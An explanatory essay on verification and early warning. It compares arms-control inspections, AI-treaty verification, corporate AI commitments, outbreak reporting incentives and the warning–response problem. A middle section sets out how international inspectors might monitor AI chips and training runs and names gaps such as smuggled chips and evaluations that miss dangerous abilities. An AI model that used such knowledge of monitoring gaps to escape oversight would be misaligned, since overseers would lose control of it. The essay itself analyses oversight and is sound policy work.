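*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) explains why states often refuse more inspection. Inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also learn where a state keeps its forces, how its defences work or how weak it is. A rival could use that knowledge in an attack. The inspected state therefore wants to allow less access than the other side needs, and sometimes no level of access is acceptable to both.

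Extending the example slightly shows how this happens. Suppose inspections range from none (0 per cent) to complete (100 per cent), and the chance of catching a cheat rises in proportion. Both states then need inspections of at least 67 per cent. But exposure also harms the inspected state in proportion to the level of inspection, and that state will sign only if the harm is no greater than the 10 it gains from the halt.

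| Harm from complete exposure | Most inspection a state will accept | Inspection needed | Is a deal possible? |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 5 | 100% | 67% | Yes |
| 12 | 83% | 67% | Yes |
| 20 | 50% | 67% | No |
| 20, with methods that reveal half as much | 100% | 67% | Yes |

In the third row, both states would still rather halt than race, and neither is necessarily planning to cheat. The last row shows one solution, which is to find inspection methods that detect cheating equally well but reveal less other information.

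Coe and Vaynman present evidence of this trade-off from great-power competition between the world wars, the Cold War and Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. UN inspectors had sweeping rights in Iraq, but Saddam Hussein's government obstructed them, complaining that they spied for the United States. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services. In December 1998, just after the inspectors left, American and British aircraft bombed some of the units that protected him. Investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stocks of banned weapons in 1991, but its obstruction had convinced Washington that it was still hiding them.

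The theory is hard to test because a government that plans to cheat will also complain that inspections threaten its security. Even the Iraqi case is ambiguous, since Saddam had hidden a large biological weapons programme from the inspectors until 1995.

### Biological weapons: the failure of 2001

The talks on a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention failed on both sides of this trade-off. The chairman's draft would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes and certain high-security laboratories and vaccine plants. A new organisation would have sent small teams to a random selection of these sites and investigated suspected violations. The host government would have kept some control over what the visitors saw.

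In the summer of 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention and told the other delegations that amendments couldn't fix it. He argued that inspections would rarely expose violations, because a plant that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. He also argued that inspectors might learn the secrets of American biodefence laboratories and drug companies.

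A few weeks later the *New York Times* disclosed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small germ plant made from commercially available equipment. Officials described both as defensive research into what an enemy might do. The plant supported Mahley's first argument by showing how ordinary such a facility can look. But the disclosure also suggested that the US government wanted to avoid awkward questions about its own work, a less respectable reason for opposing visits.

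Several developing countries wanted an end to export restrictions on biological equipment, and some governments had fought to weaken the visits. The draft might have failed or lost most of its force even without the American refusal.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why some technologies are harder to control than others. Checks must be more intrusive when inspectors can't easily tell military from civilian use, and they reveal more unrelated information when the technology is deeply integrated into the rest of a country's armed forces and economy. Biology is hard to control for both reasons.

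### Nuclear missiles: inspections that worked

Nuclear missiles are much easier to inspect, because they have no civilian use and satellites can see their silos. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missile launchers but not their warheads. Each country could count the other's launchers from space, but not its warheads.

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile, the hosts covered its warheads, and the inspectors counted the covered objects without seeing their design. The two sides carried out 328 inspections, according to the US State Department. The covers served the same purpose as the better methods in the last row of the table.

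The two governments halted inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed them. A year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts. President Vladimir Putin said Russia couldn't admit American inspectors to its nuclear bases while the West was helping Ukraine attack them. Washington denied that this justified the suspension. But the complaint illustrates the transparency trade-off, because inspections are more dangerous for the host when the inspecting country is arming its enemy.

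New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no treaty that limits the two largest nuclear arsenals. Putin had proposed in September 2025 that both sides keep to the treaty's numerical limits for another year, but this wouldn't have restored inspections. The Quincy Institute warns that the United States, Russia and China are all modernising their arsenals.

New START's inspections had worked for nine years. The war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal, which New START didn't cover, explain the treaty's end better than a flaw in the inspection method does. Governments had also abandoned three earlier agreements, on intermediate-range missiles, observation flights and conventional forces in Europe.

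### Public trust during COVID-19

In a pandemic, a government also depends on its citizens to follow its advice and accept its vaccines. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) tried to explain why some of 177 countries and territories had far more infections than others between January 2020 and September 2021. Because official counts miss many cases, they used modelled estimates, which they adjusted for conditions that no government could quickly change, such as income, population density and the seasonal pattern of respiratory disease. They then looked for links with 12 indices of pandemic preparedness, seven measures of healthcare capacity and ten social and political conditions.

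Preparedness scores had no meaningful association with infections or with the share of infected people who died. Trust did have an association with infections. Denmark was at about the 75th percentile for trust. If every country had at least matched it, the model implies these reductions in infections worldwide:

| Kind of trust raised to Denmark's level | Fewer infections | 95% uncertainty interval |
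|---|---:|---:|
| Trust in government | 12.9% | 5.7% to 17.8% |
| Trust between people | 40.3% | 24.3% to 51.4% |

Both kinds of trust also went with higher vaccination rates in middle- and high-income countries, which is one way they could have reduced infections.

These reductions would be real only if trust caused the difference. Countries where people trust each other also tend to have less corruption, less inequality and better public services, and any of these could be the cause instead. People may also trust a government because it is competent. Trust surveys are hard to compare between a democracy and a country where criticising the government is dangerous. The team also tested 29 factors against two outcomes. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about three of those 58 tests would look significant by chance alone. The result on trust between people is unlikely to be due to chance,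 because its interval is far from zero, but a hidden common cause could still explain it.

The weak result for preparedness may partly come from the data. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, found that better-prepared countries recorded more of their infections and deaths, which can make them look worse than countries that missed theirs. The model corrects for some of this, but it still depends on what countries reported. (One of the institutions behind the 2024 study, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, helps produce a leading preparedness index and so has an interest in defending it.)

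The evidence therefore suggests only that an emergency plan is less effective where people don't believe the officials who announce it. It can't show how much a government would gain by trying to raise trust, or how quickly it could raise it. It also doesn't measure trust between governments.

### What inspectors could check in AI

AI inspectors could start with the hardware. Developers train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, in data centres that use as much electricity as a town.

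Large AI training runs are easier to check for because they need so many chips. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might average 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, one chip would need almost 800 years to reach the threshold, and about 2,900 chips would need 100 days. Inspectors can therefore ignore home computers and concentrate on large sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes this the first step, and the second is to confirm that the chips at those sites aren't carrying out a large training run. The study uses the size of the run as a proxy for danger because researchers don't yet understand the dangers well enough to check for them directly.

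| Subject | What inspectors could establish | Possible means | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | How many a country has, and where | Sales and customs records, counts on site, location features in the chips | Incomplete records of chips already sold |
| Data centres | Where the large ones are and how much power they use | Satellite images, electricity records, visits | A view from outside doesn't identify the program |
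| Large training runs | Whether a site is training a model, and how large the run is | Resident inspectors, monitoring devices, interviews with staff | Much of the equipment is unbuilt or untested |
| Deployed models | Whether the model in use is the one that evaluators approved | Digital fingerprints, repeated tests | Tests can miss dangerous abilities |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty under which inspectors would continuously monitor chip use at declared sites. The treaty would also allow limits on how fast chips exchange data. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, but answering users' questions can be done with far fewer, so slower connections could block large training runs while leaving existing services online. If inspectors couldn't be confident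 about what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Checking that a chip is off is much easier than checking what it is computing, but idle data centres would cost their owners billions of dollars.

Inspectors could look for forbidden training runs by checking a random sample of a site's chips. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would give a record of the run to inspectors, who would repeat short sections of it to see whether the results matched the fingerprints. If a forbidden run used 5 per cent of the chips, a random sample of 60 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If it used 1 per cent, inspectors would need to sample about 300 for the same chance. These numbers hardly depend on the size of the site.

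Sampling requires a complete list of the chips, and no such list exists. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." If the leading manufacturer and the American government can't say where all the restricted chips are, an international inspectorate wouldn't know either when it began work.

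*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification, so that inspectors don't have to rely on one method. One layer uses security features inside AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If each layer missed a violation half the time, and the layers were fully independent, all six would miss it in only one case in 64. But some of the technology doesn't exist yet, and nobody has tested the system against the resources of a hostile state.

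AI inspections also face the transparency trade-off. A monitor that could read everything on a chip could copy a company's model or reveal a military project. Researchers therefore want devices that report only whether the operator is obeying the rule, much as the covers let inspectors count warheads without seeing them. But both governments would have to trust the device. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, a finished model looks as hard to inspect as biology, because the same software has civilian and military uses and can be built into almost anything. A large training run is more like a missile silo, since it needs a big site that is hard to hide. An agreement on training would so be easier to verify than one on how armies use their models.

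Someone also has to respond when inspectors find a violation. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies methods of both verification and enforcement, and cites a design for chips that need a renewed licence to keep working. Withholding the licence could remove a violator's advantage without a long diplomatic dispute. But whoever issued the licences could also shut down a rival's AI industry, so few states would let an adversary issue them.

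### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no joint measures. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they discussed the subject again in September 2026 during trade talks in the United States, and that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under that arrangement.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 25 September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI. The two governments also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The main difference is that the American text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

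The announcements didn't define an incident or name the officials at either end of the channel. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asked whether a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash would count. It also cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wondered how either government would convince the other that an AI agent's break-in wasn't a deliberate attack. A denial by phone may not be enough, because a government that had ordered the attack would also deny it. The channel would be more useful if the caller could send evidence the other side could check, such as the company's records of what its agents did.

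Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

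Trump and Xi's understanding that humans should stay in control of military AI appeared in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Monitoring would be extremely difficult because an inspector would need to see how commanders make decisions, which armies are especially reluctant to show a rival.

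Both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date for the next round of the dialogue, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, and Bessent expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. By early December, neither government seems to have announced that the meeting took place, though it may have gone ahead without publicity. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the commentator Gilad Abiri suggested that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

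Such talks can prepare the way for verification, but neither side has offered inspections. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected.

### How companies have kept their promises

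Governments have mostly relied on companies' promises to manage AI risks. Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including to test models for dangerous abilities and protect them from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company independently. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 judgements, and the whole team settled the rest.

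OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had joined only in July 2024, came last with 13. The average was just over half. Scores varied even more between promises:

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---:|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 17% |
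| Sharing information with government (one indicator) | 13% |

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting them. The study also gives an average of 22.9 per cent for this promise, but only 17 per cent is consistent with the company scores. The high score for marking content is misleading, because eight of the 16 companies didn't make the kinds of model that promise covers, and most of those eight received the full score anyway.

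A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company could have kept its promise in private. Publishing details of a security system may also help thieves, which is a smaller example of the transparency trade-off. But the scoring was generous about conflicting behaviour. Meta received credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also don't measure the commitments' effect, since companies may already have planned the same steps.

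At the 2024 Seoul summit, companies promised to publish frameworks with limits on the risks they would accept. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, judged twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from other dangerous industries and gave them scores from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent. These scores measure the quality of the written plans, not whether companies follow them, so they aren't comparable with the scores for the White House promises. Companies can also drop a promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

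People interviewed for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called voluntary commitments a good first step because governments can introduce them faster than laws and see how a policy works in practice. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping voluntary commitments but making each one specific, suited to the company's business and publicly verifiable.

### The White House Accord and embedded evaluators

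On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but it is voluntary and has no legal force. A company that falsely told customers it was complying might face a deception complaint, though any penalty would be for the false claim rather than the unsafe practice.

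The outside auditor is an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which had no arrangement for checking. Its value will depend on who chooses and pays the auditor, and on what the auditor may see and publish. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes a two-year experiment by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI models are harder to audit than factory emissions, but AI auditors would have the same reason to please a company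 that hires them.

Embedded evaluators, which Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September, would work inside a company instead of visiting it. They could watch how it trains and uses models long before release, when the public and most regulators see very little. But evaluators who depend on the company for access may hesitate to criticise it. They would be more credible if they could publish their findings without the company's approval and couldn't be dismissed for doing so.

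Evaluators could also help rival companies trust each other's commitments. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to pause the same kind of training, evaluators inside both companies could confirm that each had stopped, without revealing to either what the other was building. Other leading developers would also have to admit evaluators. Otherwise, the two companies would be pausing while their competitors continued work that nobody could check.

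## Why warnings come late or go unheeded

An inspector who finds a violation can only help if the finding reaches someone who believes it and is able to act. The same goes for a doctor who notices an unusual pneumonia. After a disaster, people tend to ask why nobody listened to the warnings, but sometimes there was no warning to listen to. Warnings can fail in four ways:

| Failure | What goes wrong | What would help |
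|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Nobody measures the danger | Tests, sensors, research |
| Concealment | Someone knows and doesn't tell | Making it cheaper to tell and harder to hide |
| Disbelief | The warning arrives, but its recipients doubt it | Independent confirmation, a sender with a good record |
| Inaction | The recipients believe the warning and still wait | Money, powers and plans agreed beforehand |

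Fixing one failure may not fix another. A new laboratory is little use if the health ministry suppresses its results. Even if the ministry publishes everything, foreign governments may not believe it, and officials who do may lack the budget or legal power to act.

Even rich governments often know little about catastrophic risks. Researchers at the University of Cambridge concluded that few countries are trying to understand them, and blamed weak political incentives, a lack of technical expertise and a failure of imagination in the civil service. They considered the British government ahead of its peers in assessing national risks, but thought it still needed new approaches for global catastrophes.

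### Why a government might hide an outbreak

Early reporting of an outbreak helps the whole world, while the travel and trade bans that follow hurt the country that reported it. Suppose a government discovers a new disease. If it reports the outbreak, other countries impose bans that cost it $2 billion, but foreign help cuts the chance of international spread from 20 to 5 per cent. If the disease does spread, it costs the country $5 billion and the rest of the world $500 billion. A government that conceals the outbreak faces bans only if the disease spreads and everyone finds out. The expected costs, in billions of dollars, are:

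| | Reports | Conceals |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bans | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| Disease at home | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| **Total for the country** | **2.25** | **1.40** |
| Cost to the rest of the world | 25 | 100 |

Concealment saves this government $0.85 billion and costs everyone else $75 billion. Other countries could change its choice by giving it $1 billion in aid or vaccines if it reports, which would reduce the cost of reporting to $1.25 billion. Concealment would also cost the government more than reporting if the chance that outsiders found out and imposed bans rose from 20 per cent to more than 62.5 per cent, with everything else unchanged.

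Governments have been trying to solve this problem since the first international sanitary conference in 1851. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* describes the bargain that developed from it, in which states report diseases and other states limit the measures that harm trade. The bargain has never been reliable. According to *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases*, a 2000 article, countries that hadn't reported outbreaks justified their silence by citing the harm others had suffered after reporting.

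### Evidence on bans and late reporting

Governments may report outbreaks late because they can't detect them or because they would rather not report them. The political scientist Catherine Worsnop tested both explanations in *Concealing Disease* (2019), using data on how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. She found evidence that unwillingness, as well as inability, delays reporting. Governments rarely admit to hiding an outbreak, so researchers have to infer motives from what a government stood to lose by reporting it.

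Countries have reason to fear losing trade and travel if they report an outbreak. About a quarter of states restricted trade or travel during the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2014 Ebola outbreak, against WHO advice, according to Think Global Health's *Border Management After COVID-19*. The WHO's own alarms may add to the reporting country's losses. *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision* (Worsnop and colleagues, 2022) found that more states imposed border restrictions when the WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency and again when it announced a pandemic. Some of those states were probably reacting to the spread of the virus rather than to the announcements.

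Risk alone doesn't explain which governments close their borders. In *International Border Restrictions During COVID-19 as Global Health Security Theatre* (2025), Worsnop found that nationalist governments closed borders sooner than others during COVID-19 but were slower to take measures at home. A government worried mainly about infection would have done both quickly.

The best evidence that incentives can also improve reporting comes from meningitis in Africa. After an outbreak during the 1987 Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to have a vaccine that many couldn't afford. Saudi officials reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries where the disease was common, so a country that reported cases risked trouble for its pilgrims. The incentive reversed in 1996, when an international group began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries whose reported cases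 passed a threshold.

*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examines reports from 54 African countries before and after these changes. Under the Hajj rules, an additional 5 per cent of the countries stopped reporting cases each year. Once the vaccine scheme began, an additional 6.2 per cent started reporting each year. Reporting of measles, which neither change covered, showed no similar shifts. The drop in reporting was largest outside the "meningitis belt", the 21 countries with a long history of outbreaks, probably because a government in the belt couldn't credibly claim to have no cases.

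The evidence is stronger for the vaccine scheme than for the Hajj rules, whose estimated effect shrank to 3.4 per cent when the researchers used measles for comparison. But the WHO standardised reporting methods when the vaccine scheme began, which may explain part of the increase. The researchers warn that such a study can't prove causation. They argue that a country with little reason to report disease won't run its surveillance well, so an incentive to conceal disease also leaves the country knowing less about it.

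Outbreaks are harder to conceal where news travels freely. China told the WHO about SARS on 11 February 2003, and later acknowledged that the outbreak had begun on 16 November 2002, 87 days earlier. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* links shorter delays to wider internet access and a freer press. But many health services lack basic resources. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, field epidemiologists named shortages of staff and diagnostic tests as major obstacles, alongside political and bureaucratic ones.

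### Omicron and the Ebola outbreak of 2026

In late November 2021, South African scientists reported finding a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, later named Omicron. Within days, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Brazil and Saudi Arabia imposed travel bans on South Africa and other African countries, according to SABC News. The African Union objected that most of the closures applied only to southern Africa, including countries with no evidence of the variant, although Omicron was already circulating worldwide.

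Two days after the announcement, scientists in Belgium identified Omicron in a woman who had returned from Egypt via Turkey, according to SAMRC (2021), South Africa's medical research council. Her case shows why a ban on travel from the country that reports a variant often comes too late. Travellers have usually carried the variant elsewhere by the time a laboratory recognises it.

WHO officials warned that the travel bans imposed after South Africa reported the Omicron variant could deter countries from reporting future variants, according to The Washington Times (2021). South Africa's foreign ministry said that "excellent science should be applauded and not punished" (Inquirer, *South Africa dismayed at 'punishment' for honesty over Omicron variant*). UN Secretary-General Guterres said Africans shouldn't be "collectively punished for identifying and sharing crucial science and health information"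 (Democracy Now!, *U.N. Chief Blasts Travel Apartheid as Nations Deny Entry to Africans*, 2021).

Governments did much the same during the Ebola outbreak of 2026. The United States and Canada barred travellers from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Uganda and South Sudan in May, when South Sudan had no confirmed case, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Afrikanische Gesundheitsbehörde kritisiert Reisebeschränkungen nach Ebola-Ausbruch* (2026). By 22 July Uganda had gone a month without a new confirmed case, but the American restriction was still in force, according to Xinhua's *Africa CDC urges U.S. to remove Ebola-related entry restriction on Uganda* (2026). In October Kenya notified the WHO of its first case within 24 hours of laboratory confirmation. Saudi Arabia barred its citizens from travelling there and halted visas for Kenyans, according to The Standard's *Africa CDC backs Kenya's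 Ebola response, criticises Saudi Arabia's travel restrictions* (2026).

South Africa and Kenya both reported quickly, so neither case shows that travel bans make governments hide outbreaks. But these cases are a biased sample, because an outbreak that a government hides and that then dies out leaves no public record. Bans can be sensible for the country that imposes them, at least early on, and its leaders answer to their own voters, so a promise never to restrict travel is hard to believe. Compensation for reporting may be easier to deliver, and Think Global Health's *Could Economic Incentives Encourage Faster Outbreak Reporting?* proposes a fund to pay it.

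### COVID-19 from December 2019 to March 2020

In May 2020 the WHO's members asked for an independent review of the response to COVID-19. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021) sets out what happened, based on published studies, interviews, submissions from governments and internal WHO documents:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 December | Doctors in Wuhan send a sample from a patient with unexplained pneumonia to a private laboratory |
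| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission sends two urgent notices to the city's hospitals |
| 31 December | The WHO learns of the outbreak; Wuhan announces 27 cases |
| 2 January | The Wuhan Institute of Virology sequences almost the whole genome of the virus |
| 5 January | The WHO alerts all governments |
| 11 January | A complete genome becomes public |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
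| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm on television that the virus spreads between people |
| 22–23 January | The WHO's emergency committee splits on whether to recommend declaring an emergency; Wuhan locks down |
| 30 January | The WHO declares an emergency, with 98 cases in 18 countries outside China |
| 11 March | The WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic, with 118,000 cases in 114 countries |

Ignorance caused some of the early delay. Nobody had seen this virus before, and in December the evidence that it spread between people wasn't conclusive. Ignorance persisted outside China, where health services at first tested only people with symptoms who had recently been to Wuhan. They were likely to miss anyone who had caught the virus locally.

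Concealment is hard to measure. The WHO learned of the COVID-19 outbreak from Taiwan's disease control agency, an online alert service and a public bulletin that its Beijing office noticed, rather than from a formal Chinese notification. Nine days passed between the sequencing of the first near-complete genome of the virus and the publication of a full one. On 3 January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned his colleagues. The Independent Panel praised the diligence of Wuhan's clinicians and said that it didn't intend to assign blame.

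Disbelief caused further delay in late January. The Independent Panel thinks the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, eight days before the WHO declared one. It also thinks the WHO could have told countries to assume, until evidence showed otherwise, that the virus spread between people. The WHO had said only that such spread was possible, because its rules led it to base advice on the balance of existing evidence.

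### February 2020

The declaration of 30 January was the strongest warning the WHO could give. The emergency committee said that countries could still interrupt the spread by finding and isolating cases, tracing contacts and keeping people apart. Most governments took no forceful action until March, and the Independent Panel called February 2020 "a lost month". More time passed between the declaration and the pandemic announcement (41 days) than between the first laboratory sample and the declaration (37 days).

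According to the Independent Panel, governments delayed because many didn't sufficiently understand the threat or know how to respond, and because waiting looked cheaper than acting while the consequences were uncertain. The first reason is partly disbelief, but the second can delay even a government that takes a warning seriously. Some governments also lacked the means to act. In early February the WHO warned of delays of four to six months in supplies of masks and protective suits.

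Other governments received the same alerts and acted. Among 28 countries whose responses the Independent Panel studied in depth, China, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam pursued aggressive containment. SARS had hit East and South-East Asia hardest in 2003, and governments there had since set up clear chains of command for the next outbreak. Officials who already have a plan can start it when an alarm comes, without first having to devise a policy and persuade their colleagues to fund it.

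The comparison has weaknesses. The Independent Panel chose its 28 countries partly for their good, average or bad results, and it judged their strategies with the benefit of hindsight, as it acknowledged. Geography also helped some of the successful countries, especially New Zealand. But the alerts of 5 and 30 January went to everyone, so a lack of warning can't explain why some governments acted so much later than others.

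Vaccine developers acted before the declaration. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which donors had set up in 2017 to fund vaccine research, was supporting some of the first candidates by 20 January, when the world had fewer than 600 reported cases. It already had money and a mandate to spend it on such threats. If the virus had disappeared, the coalition would have wasted a few research grants, whereas a government that closed its schools would have disrupted the whole country.

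### The warning–response problem

Researchers who study intelligence and conflict prevention call the gap between receiving a warning and acting on it the warning–response problem. Meyer, De Franco and Otto, in *Warning about War* (2019), treat it as a problem of persuasion. They ask when and why warnings get policymakers to pay attention, change their minds and act, and why some are dismissed.

Even a specific warning can go unheeded when people doubt its source. In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, the commander of the UN force in Rwanda, reported that an informant knew of hidden weapons and of plans to exterminate Tutsi. Dallaire wanted to seize the weapons, but he admitted in his cable that the informant might be leading him into a trap. UN headquarters forbade the raid because it considered such action outside the force's mandate. The deaths of 18 American soldiers after a raid in Somalia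 three months earlier had also increased caution. The genocide began in April and killed at least half a million people.

An official can have good reason to ignore a fairly reliable warning if the event is rare. Suppose a severe outbreak begins in one year out of 100. An agency raises the alarm in 90 per cent of those years, but also in 10 per cent of ordinary years. Over 1,000 years, it would correctly warn of 9 of the 10 severe outbreaks but raise 99 false alarms in the other 990 years. Only 9 of its 108 alarms, or about 8 per cent, would be correct.

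Whether to act on an 8 per cent chance of a real outbreak depends on the cost of acting and the losses it would prevent. Suppose closing schools and borders costs $20 billion. If the closure would prevent $200 billion in losses from a real outbreak, it is worth about $17 billion on average, which is less than it costs, so the official should wait. If it would prevent $1 trillion, it is worth $83 billion, and the official should act. A cheap first step may make sense in either case. A testing programme that costs $1 billion and would prevent a tenth of the $200 billion in losses is worth about $1.7 billion.

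Independent evidence changes the decision quickly. If a second agency with the same record but its own data also raises the alarm, the probability rises from 8 to 45 per cent, but it doesn't change if that agency only repeats the first one's information. Inaction in February 2020 is therefore harder to excuse than caution in early January, because by February governments had seen Wuhan lock down and the virus spread locally in several countries, and neither depended on the WHO's judgement. But none of the WHO's five previous emergency declarations had been followed by a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, which made waiting feel safer than it was.

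The sender's credibility matters for the same reason. If the official suspects that the agency raises the alarm in 30 per cent of ordinary years, the probability falls to about 3 per cent. The University of Bath's *Do Warnings Work?* notes that recipients may see a warning as an attempt to deflect blame. An agency that warns about everything can't later be accused of missing something, but its warnings carry little information.

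False alarms can also end careers. In 1976, after swine flu killed a soldier in New Jersey, the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. It stopped the programme when some of those vaccinated developed a rare paralysing disorder, and the head of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job. Officials who do prevent a disaster may face similar criticism, because their success looks much like a false alarm.

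Hindsight bias leads people to overestimate how predictable a disaster was. In the example, investigators who studied only the ten severe outbreaks would find that officials had received a warning before nine of them. They might conclude that the officials ignored an excellent agency, because they wouldn't see the 99 false alarms. Roberta Wohlstetter similarly argued in her 1962 study of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor that the relevant signals stood out afterwards, but that a great deal of misleading information had surrounded them beforehand. A fair test of a warning system has to count false alarms as well as disasters.

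People who issue warnings can make them more likely to be heeded. Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, argues that decision-makers aren't always solely to blame for delays. He advises experts to learn how policymakers work, to take risks, and to spell out both the expected consequences and what the recipient can do about them. This could reduce disbelief, and a specific recommendation gives a willing official a first step. It won't help much when the official understands the danger but would bear most of the burden of preventing it.

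### What the climate panel changed

Governments can also reduce disbelief by assessing the evidence together. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies founded in 1988. The IPCC has volunteer scientists review published studies, rather than doing its own research. The scientists respond to comments from governments and other experts, and government delegates then approve the summary line by line. This is slow, but a government that has approved a sentence can't easily dispute it in later negotiations.

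The IPCC became more certain about the human role in climate change with each report. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry rose over the same period (the figures are approximate):

| Report | Finding on human influence | Emissions that year, billion tonnes |
|---|---|---:|
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a discernible influence | 23 |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the warming of the past 50 years | 26 |
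| 2007 | Very likely (at least 90 per cent) | 31 |
| 2013 | Humans extremely likely (at least 95 per cent) to be the main cause | 35 |
| 2021 | Unequivocal that humans have warmed the climate | 37 |

Few governments in climate negotiations now dispute the basic science. They argue about who should cut emissions, how fast and at whose expense. Better evidence can't settle those questions or remove the temptation to free ride. In 2014 a draft IPCC summary included charts that grouped emissions by countries' income, but delegates removed them because the grouping had implications for who should pay.

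Rising emissions don't prove that the IPCC failed, because nobody can observe how much the world would have emitted without it. Its first report, in 1990, helped bring about the UN climate convention two years later. Growth in emissions slowed from about 3 per cent a year in the 2000s to under 1 per cent in the following decade or so. Cheaper solar power and slower growth in Chinese coal use explain some of the slowdown.

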